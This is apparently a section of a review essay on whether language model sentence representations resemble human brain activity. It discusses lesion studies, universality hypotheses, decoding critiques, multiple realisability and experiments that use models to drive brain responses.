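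Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, damaged language models and measured how their match with brain activity changed. They used six multilingual models and brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. To find the most important weights, they tuned each model on each language and multiplied every weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They then set about 1% of the weights to zero, choosing those that were important in all three languages.

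This cut the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60% on average, with losses concentrated in temporal and frontal language areas. Removing weights important for only one language had a smaller effect, which was largest in native speakers of that language. Removing the English weights also affected the match for French more than for Chinese, and removing the French weights affected the match for English more than for Chinese. Cui and colleagues conclude that a core shared by all three languages supports most of the match, with smaller specialised parts built into it.

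The damage to the core was so severe that the 60% figure is difficult to interpret. In one of the models, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than choosing at random from the model's whole vocabulary. A model in that state has lost nearly everything it learned, so it would be surprising if its vectors still predicted the brain well. Zeroing randomly chosen weights controlled for removing weights in general, but not for a breakdown of this size. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose varying how much is removed and comparing lesions that harm word prediction equally but affect different weights. The shared core is a good candidate for what the models and the brain share only if damaging it harms the brain match more than other damage that is just as harmful to prediction.

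Recordings from single neurons suggest what a common core might look like in the brain. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports that in bilingual people, most individual neurons in the hippocampus respond differently to the two languages, but the pattern of relations between meanings is similar in both. If this also holds in the language network, RSA should find the common structure more easily than a method that requires each voxel to respond the same way to both languages. A stricter test would fit a regression that predicts English speakers' brain responses from English text, then use it unchanged to predict Chinese speakers' responses from the Chinese text.

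### Do all good models share the same dimensions?

The universality hypothesis makes a claim about every component of a model's vectors rather than proposing particular content. *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), the programme of a debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) conference, sets out the hypothesis that people share the components that different networks have in common, but not those peculiar to one network. This is a much stronger form of the 2018 conjecture because it covers all the information that networks share and excludes everything else.

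Eghbal Hosseini, who argued for the hypothesis in that debate, had tested it with colleagues in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*. They looked for sentences that language models represent alike, meaning that the same pairs are similar in each model, and for sentences that the models represent differently. The models predicted brain responses better for the sentences they represent alike, and a parallel experiment with images gave a similar result. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models match the brain because high-performing networks and brains have converged on the same representations.

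Part of such a result follows from arithmetic. If two models' distances between sentences are uncorrelated, their average correlation with the brain can't be higher than 0.71, because the brain can't closely resemble both. Actual scores are far below that limit, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more serious alternative is that models agree most about sentences with clear, distinct topics, which would also be the easiest to predict from brain scans. The result would then be evidence of an effect of topic rather than of universal representations.

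Looking at each model separately would help test universality. If universality is right, even the best model should predict the brain less well on sentences that the models represent differently. If it is wrong, one model should keep predicting the brain on those sentences while the others fail, because the brain happens to share that model's peculiarities.

The expert models of Sourati and colleagues are a small counterexample to strict universality, because they tended to match their own brain regions slightly better than the other experts did. The differences between the experts are by definition not common to all of them, yet they correspond to differences within the brain. The language-specific weights that Cui and colleagues removed are also evidence against strict universality. Both effects are small, so universality may still be roughly true even if the strict version is false.

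If the hypothesis is right, and only the part of a model that it shares with other models matches the brain, then studies like the one from 2018 can't use a low score to show that a model's training task is unlike the brain's. A low score would show only that the model has less of the shared part, or that other information dilutes it. According to the CCN programme, model comparison would then be futile.

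The Platonic representation hypothesis, a related but more ambitious idea, is that models converge on a representation of the real world as they grow and improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* examines this hypothesis against 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. If brains had converged on that representation too, models' representations should keep becoming more like the brain's as the models improve. But the Pythia models' brain scores levelled off or fell while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve.

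### One state or several

Gauthier and Ivanova thought it highly unlikely that the brain's response to a sentence lies in one universal semantic space. They expected it to combine the activity of several brain networks, each with its own representation. They recommended dividing a model's features into sets and testing which brain areas respond to each set.

Later results mostly support them. The topic network does especially well in the medial prefrontal cortex, caption vectors do well in high-level visual areas, and representations close to plain word vectors do best in the auditory cortex. If a single state produced every match, one kind of model should do best in every region, apart from differences in noise.

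The candidates also overlap in content. A sentence that rates high on music, sound and touch is probably about an instrument, so the 65 properties contain much of the information about topic. A detailed description of a scene contains information about both properties and topic. A topic network can therefore match a brain area that responds to properties, and vice versa. Because these kinds of information occur together in ordinary text, adding up the shares of variance that different studies report would count much of the same variance several times.

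Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that the correlation with brain activity is specific to models trained on human language, so it can't come from just any structured sequence. The correlation also depends on the models' position vectors, which should not be needed if it came from topic alone. But position is also one of the confounds that raise brain scores, so this dependence doesn't necessarily show that word order matters to the match.

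Several overlapping kinds of information explain the evidence better than a single common state does. The difference between these views is partly a matter of description, because a single space with many dimensions, weighted differently in each brain area, would look much the same. But they imply different results when researchers remove the part that all the models share. The match between the models and the brain should disappear everywhere if there is one common state, but only in some areas if there are several kinds of information, as in the example with topic, length and concreteness.

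### An experiment that could decide

To separate the candidates, researchers need sentences in which topic and scene vary independently. Four sentences can illustrate the design:

| | Easy to picture | Hard to picture |
|---|---|---|
| Music | The musician squeezed the accordion by the fire. | The accordion slowly gained popularity. |
| Metalwork | The blacksmith squeezed the bellows by the fire. | Wrought iron slowly gained popularity. |

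If topic produces the match, the brain's responses should be most alike within each row. If the described scene produces it, responses to the musician and blacksmith sentences should be similar, and responses to the other two should be hard to predict. The 65 properties predict a pattern between these two, which researchers can calculate from the ratings before the experiment. A full set would need hundreds of sentences on many topics, each presented several times in random order so that sentences on the same topic are not grouped together.

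The analysis would start with encoders from unrelated families, so that their overlap doesn't merely reflect a common ancestor. Using separate text, researchers would find the combinations of dimensions that all the encoders can predict from each other. They would then remove one candidate F from this common part C by regression:

remainder = C − FW

Here W holds the weights that best predict C from F. For topic, F could be the 64 category scores from the Wikipedia network, and for properties it could be the 65 ratings, so the two would be almost equal in size. For scenes, F could be the features that a vision network extracts from pictures of what each sentence describes. The effects of sentence length, position and word rate would have to be removed first.

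The remaining dimensions are then used to predict brain activity for topics left out of the fitting. If removing one candidate reduces accuracy much more than removing the same number of random dimensions, and removing the others reduces it little, that candidate is the best description of the shared state. If each candidate matters in different brain areas, and the match disappears only when all of them are removed, the models and the brain share several kinds of information rather than one underlying state. Half the participants could be bilingual and read every sentence in both languages, which would show whether a regression fitted in one language still works in the other.

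## When prediction justifies calling a model brain-like

The last premise in the case for universal encoders (premise 4) is that the content shared by sentence vectors and brain activity belongs to human sentence processing. Researchers would still need to show this even if they knew exactly what that content was. A scan can contain information about a sentence that the reader's brain never uses to understand it. A model can also arrive at the same information as the brain in a completely different way.

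### Four claims of increasing strength

"Brain-like" can mean at least four things. Let v be a model's vector for a sentence, and let b be the part of the brain's response that depends on the sentence.

1. The vector predicts activity. Some function f, fitted to other sentences, makes f(v) correlate with b.
2. The vector carries the same information. Anyone who knew v could work out b, and anyone who knew b could work out v.
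3. The vector has the same format, or geometry. Turning v into b takes only a rotation and a change of scale, so the same pairs of sentences are close together in both.
4. The same process produces and uses it. The model and the brain reach v and b through corresponding steps, and later steps use them in corresponding ways.

The second and third claims differ because a system can store information in a form that is hard to use. The autoencoder in the 2018 probing study probably stored a sentence's words in its vector, but a simple classifier could rarely identify them from that vector.

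| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts activity | accurate predictions for new passages, beyond what length, position and timing can predict | the content, if two properties merely occur together in the test sentences |
| Same information | predictions in both directions that hold up when topic, scene and structure vary separately | how easily each system can use the information |
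| Same format | matching distances, even between sentences built from the same words | the steps that lead to the representation |
| Same process | matching intermediate steps, and matching errors when something disrupts a step | the physical hardware |

Gauthier and Ivanova wrote that the vectors "appear to capture aspects of human sentence processing relatively well". If this means that vectors and brains share some information, later studies support it, at least for word meaning and general subject. The evidence that they share a format is much weaker, because distances between most transformers' sentence vectors matched the brain poorly when sentences used the same words but differed in who did what. The 2018 scores provide no evidence about whether models and brains process sentences in the same way, because the decoders used only the finished vectors.

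### What produces and uses a representation

Gauthier and Ivanova had a more basic objection to inferring representations from decoding scores. They argue that a brain representation is something that particular mechanisms compute and other systems use to produce behaviour. Without an account of both, any brain activity that varies with some aspect of a sentence's meaning would count as a "semantic representation". They draw on philosophers such as David Papineau and Fred Dretske, who hold that a claim about representation is incomplete unless it specifies what produces the representation and what uses it.

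In their own results, vectors from the translation and caption networks could be decoded from brain activity with above-chance accuracy, although people in the scanner were neither translating into French nor looking for a matching photograph. A good score therefore does not show that the brain has a model's representation in the full sense, which would require readers to be doing both tasks. The decoding probably worked because these tasks need some of the same information as reading.

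This objection applies especially to universal encoders. During training, an entailment classifier takes InferSent's vector as input, but developers then discard that classifier so that other people can attach their own. The vector is useful because it isn't tied to one task, so we can infer very little from a match with it about what the brain does next. A defender could reply that the brain also uses its representation of a sentence for many purposes, such as answering a question, forming a mental image or remembering a fact. That may be true, but decoding scores don't test whether the brain uses one representation for all of these.

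Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against the same inference, which they call the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from brain activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Their main counterexamples come from vision, where researchers know more about what each area does. In one experiment, a decoder identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from area V5, although V5 specialises in motion. A linear decoder uses any difference it can find between patterns, whether or not the rest of the brain uses it. Failure to decode information is also poor evidence that an area lacks it. Decoders applied to fMRI scans of monkeys could not identify individual faces from an area whose single neurons clearly distinguish them.

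Linking decoding to behaviour gives better evidence. In another experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people had to tell shapes apart. Two visual regions contained information about the shape's category, but the information disappeared in only one of them when people answered wrongly, so that region is the better candidate for guiding the answer. Ritchie and colleagues recommend going further by using distances between brain patterns to predict people's similarity judgements or reaction times.

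The Pereira recordings can't support such a test, because the participants only read the sentences, and Fodor and colleagues took the similarity ratings from people who had not been scanned.

Gauthier and Ivanova propose three remedies:

- Commit to a mechanism and a task. Their example is a 2008 vision study by Kay and colleagues, which predicted brain activity from filters that detect edges at particular positions and angles. Neuroscientists already had evidence that early visual areas use such filters, so the model's success supported a specific account of how the brain processes an image.
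- Divide the feature space. Wehbe and colleagues labelled every word of a story with visual, syntactic, semantic and discourse features, then tested which brain regions each set predicted.
- Measure explained variance, which requires encoding models rather than decoders.

Researchers have since used the second and third remedies widely, for example to separate sentence length from meaning. The first is still rare. Even the role-based hybrid that did well on Fodor and colleagues' sentences is a hypothesis only about format, since nobody proposes that the brain assigns roles the way GPT-4 does.

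### The same rhythm from different mechanisms

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can carry it out. Feathered and metal wings both produce flight, so flight alone is not enough to identify the kind of wing. A well-known example in language research involves a brain rhythm.

In 2016, Ding and colleagues played people a stream of one-syllable words, about four per second, in which every four words formed a sentence, such as "dry fur rubs skin". The sound had only the rhythm of the words, but MEG recordings also showed peaks at the rate of the two-word phrases, about twice a second, and of the sentences, about once a second. This looked like direct evidence that listeners build phrases and sentences.

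A model that builds such structures does produce the same peaks. In *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, Martin and Doumas (2017) used a network that explicitly represents the relations between words and phrases by the timing of its units' activity.

However, Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, obtained the peaks from a model without any sentence structure. They replaced each word with a vector of about 300 numbers, similar to GloVe's, and measured the rhythms in the resulting sequence. Nouns tend to have similar vectors, and so do verbs. Every second word was a noun and every fourth a verb, so similar vectors recurred at the phrase and sentence rates. Although the model never combined words, it reproduced the main pattern in all five of the original conditions, including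 Chinese sentences whose phrases had other lengths, for which the twice-a-second peak nearly vanished.

In *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022) added a third model, a neural network trained to analyse grammar, and found that it also showed a peak at the sentence rate. They conclude that the recordings alone can't show which kind of computation the brain performs. Frank and Yang also say that their result doesn't rule out sentence structure but shows only that the rhythm doesn't require it.

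Models that predict the same result in one experiment can predict different results in another, so the question can be answered despite multiple realisability. Frank and Yang proposed keeping the adjectives and verbs in place and replacing the nouns with random words of other types. The slow rhythm should then disappear if it depends on sentences, whereas the word-vector model predicts that it will remain. A later EEG study, *Hierarchy, Not Lexical Regularity, Modulates Low-Frequency Neural Synchrony During Language Comprehension* (2022), supports the explanation based on sentence structure, as its title indicates. Ten Oever and colleagues add that a good model should explain many findings and produce the structured meanings that people get from sentences, as well as fit the brain data.

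The same problem affects the scores used to compare networks with brains. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested these scores on a case with a known answer, using an artificial vision network in place of the brain. They compared how well six architectures, including the target's own, predicted its noise-free activity. With regression, the correct architecture usually scored highest, but for several layers a wrong one did. For example, a network with recurrent connections scored highest for a target that had none. With a measure closely related to RSA, the correct architecture scored highest each time, although some wrong ones came close. Brain recordings are much noisier, so identifying the brain's architecture this way should be harder.

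### Convergence and the precedent of vision

The best argument on the other side is that the match recurs across too many models and datasets to be an accident of one architecture or one set of scans. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022) reports that many different language models predicted the brain responses of 102 people to written sentences. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024) finds common geometric patterns in brain recordings and in model vectors for words in context, which is relevant to the format of the representations as well as to prediction.

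The training data matter too. Parra compared language models with three networks that had learned the same task, filling in missing items, from protein sequences instead of text. The protein networks had brain scores of 0.03 or lower, while the weakest comparable text model reached 0.23. The task alone therefore can't produce the match. But a network that has learned nothing about language is bound to represent sentences badly, so this comparison supports the claim that text models and the brain represent some of the same information, but doesn't test whether they process sentences in the same way.

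Convergence is most convincing when the models and datasets are independent, but here they often aren't. Most language models learn from similar text. In the 2021 recordings, much of the agreement between datasets disappeared once researchers removed leakage between neighbouring sentences.

Vision researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in the visual cortex well, and later used such networks to design images that changed the activity of monkeys' visual areas as intended. This success encouraged language researchers to try the same approach. But many very different vision networks now predict activity in the visual cortex about equally well, so prediction scores no longer help much in choosing between them.

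Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a clearer standard. Researchers should compare two sets of distances:

between brains: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of individuals i and j

between the model and brains: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every individual i

Here Xᵢ is the activity recorded from individual i, Xₘ is the model's activity for the same stimuli, and M is the chosen measure. A model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. On several vision benchmarks, models already reach about 90% of the similarity between individuals, which Feather and colleagues take as a reason to build harder benchmarks. A small sample also makes the test easier to pass. The larger Pereira experiment had eight readers, which would give only eight distances for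 the model, so the test could miss a real difference.

A model can also match one brain region as well as another person's brain does without having the right relation to other regions. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested this with 47 vision models and scans of ten people watching short videos. Each visual region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern of resemblances is very similar across people. A model layer that really corresponds to a region should therefore show the same pattern. Even the top-ranked models often failed to show it, and models that had tied on the ordinary score differed sharply in how well they reproduced it. They conclude that ordinary scores may be enough to choose a model for predicting brain activity, but that claims of similar computation need stronger evidence.

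Jia applied a similar test to language models. Of 2,304 comparisons between profiles, 1,224 (53%) were positive, close to the 50% expected from random signs, and none passed once Jia added controls. To check the test, Jia used one brain recording as the "model" of another. This worked in one dataset when both recordings came from repeated sessions, but failed in another when they came from different people. In that second dataset, then, failing the test is only weak evidence against a language model, because a human brain fails it too.

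### Changing the brain's response with chosen sentences

Intervention is a stricter test of a model than predicting brain responses to existing sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a model to choose new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, then scanned new participants as they read them.

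First, five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences once, in random order. Averaging the brain responses over the left-hemisphere language network and the five readers gave one number per sentence. A ridge regression then predicted this number from GPT2-XL's vector for the sentence's last token. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

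The team then ran about 1.8 million sentences from nine text collections through the model and kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses (such as "Turin loves me not, nor will") and the 250 with the lowest (such as "We were sitting on the couch"). In three new readers, the first set produced responses 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and the second set produced responses 97.5% lower. In four more people, who read the two kinds in separate blocks, the differences were in the same directions but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%, so their size evidently depends on the experiment's design.

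The model also predicted differences between individual sentences. Its predictions correlated with the new readers' responses at 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences and at 0.30 across the ordinary sentences alone. Tuckute and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would have reached 0.62 and 0.39.

This is much better evidence than a high score on the Pereira data, because the sentences and readers were new and neighbouring sentences didn't come from the same passage. The regression also had to extrapolate to sentences far stranger than most in its training set. GPT2-XL's vectors clearly contain information about what makes the language network respond strongly, and that information generalises across people.

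Response strength is only one number, though. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" probably produce about equally strong responses, so a model that didn't encode who thanked whom could control the network just as well. Sentences with unrelated meanings can also produce equally strong responses. Control over response strength therefore doesn't show that the model and the brain represent the meaning of a sentence alike.

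The model may have largely picked up on how hard a sentence is to process. Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of the sentences and found stronger responses to those that were surprising, seemed uncommon or were hard to picture. Sentences of middling grammaticality and plausibility produced stronger responses than either ordinary sentences or near-nonsense. Surprise alone predicted the responses much less well than GPT2-XL's vectors did, so the vectors capture more than surprise. But the team didn't scan people reading sentences chosen for surprise alone, so the study doesn't show how much of the control over brain responses needs a language model.

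The experiment also can't show that GPT's way of processing language is especially brain-like, because BERT predicted brain responses to the ordinary sentences well too. Tuckute and colleagues claim similarity only "at the level of representations", not in how models and brains implement them.

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tried to control which content drives a brain response. They fitted encoding models to the brain responses of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories, then used a language model to summarise in a few words what each of 51 voxels responded to, such as food preparation. A language model then wrote stories with a paragraph for each summary, and the same people returned to the scanner. In 41 of the 51 voxels, the response was stronger for the matching paragraph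 than for the others.

The explanations could also distinguish similar brain regions. At first, three areas that respond to places each reacted to paragraphs meant for the others. In new stories designed to activate one area but not the others, location names selectively activated the first area and descriptions of unappetising food the second, but no explanation singled out the third.

These results come closer to showing shared information, because they link particular content to particular places in the brain. But the intervention tests the short verbal explanation, which the encoding model only suggested. Antonello and colleagues also point out that a successful explanation may not be the only one, since a voxel can respond to several kinds of content. In both experiments, researchers changed the sentence and observed the brain, but they didn't change a step inside the brain to see whether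 comprehension then failed as the model predicts.

### One vector and a sentence that unfolds in time

A sentence vector is the final result of a computation, while people interpret a sentence as they hear it. *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* (2024) gives the example "The boy who chased the cat was …". The listener has to connect "was" with "boy", although "cat" is nearer, before knowing how the sentence ends. A listener may also guess wrongly and have to revise. The final vector need not reflect any of these steps, so two systems can produce the same vector even if one revised its interpretation several times and the other waited for the last word.

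The studies of the Pereira data can't detect such differences, since they compare one vector with one brain response per sentence. Some older encoders are closer to people in this respect than newer ones. Skip-Thought, for example, processes a sentence word by word, while BERT processes all the words in parallel. But the comparisons used only Skip-Thought's final state, not the earlier ones.

Electrodes on the brain can follow the process more closely. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They used each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers to predict brain activity at many moments before and after each word. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers best predicted later activity. For words that the model had predicted correctly, the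 correlation between a layer's depth and the time when it best predicted activity was 0.85. In the temporal pole, these times ranged from about 100 milliseconds before a word began to about 400 milliseconds after. In the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex, the times did not follow the order of the layers.

As a control, the team created artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the order of brain activity significantly better, so a gradual shift from one representation to the other can't fully explain the result. Early and late layers also predicted some activity that the best middle layer did not. Antonello and Huth had found that GPT-2's last layer did not add any such unique predictions in fMRI, perhaps because fMRI combines responses that occur within the same second.

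This is the most direct evidence so far for a similarity in process, but it concerns the order in which information appears, not the operations that produce it. Almost any system that starts with a word and gradually adds context would show an order of this kind. Neighbouring layers are also very similar, so the 48 points are not independent. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 works through a stack of separate layers, while the brain seems to run through the sequence over time within one area. They suggest that a recurrent network might be a better model of the brain.

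Another approach examines the operations inside the network. A transformer uses units called attention heads to add information from other words to a word's vector. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) took the output of each of BERT's 144 heads before the network merged it into the word's vector, and used these outputs to predict the brain activity of 63 people listening to stories. The outputs predicted activity about as well as the finished vectors, although the two were almost uncorrelated. In some language regions, heads that better captured certain grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, also predicted activity better. This approach follows Gauthier and Ivanova's advice to divide the features, and the parts correspond to steps in a mechanism. But the output of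 each step is still a vector, and the brain could reach something similar by other means.

People don't always take in a sentence word by word. *A Unified Neural Time Course for Words, Phrases, and Sentences* (2026) presented whole sentences at once during MEG recordings. The response to a sentence closely resembled the response to a single word, and most regions involved in combining words did so in a single stage. Only the left anterior temporal lobe showed signs of working from left to right. The objection that people process sentences word by word is therefore strongest for speech, where the words can't arrive together, and weaker for text that is visible all at once.

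To test whether a model shares a process with the brain, researchers could use spoken sentences that express the same meaning with different structures, such as "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor was thanked by the nurse". If the model shares only the final representation, it should match brain activity once each sentence is over. If it also shares the process, its state after each word should match too, including after "the doctor was", when a listener can't yet know what happened to the doctor.
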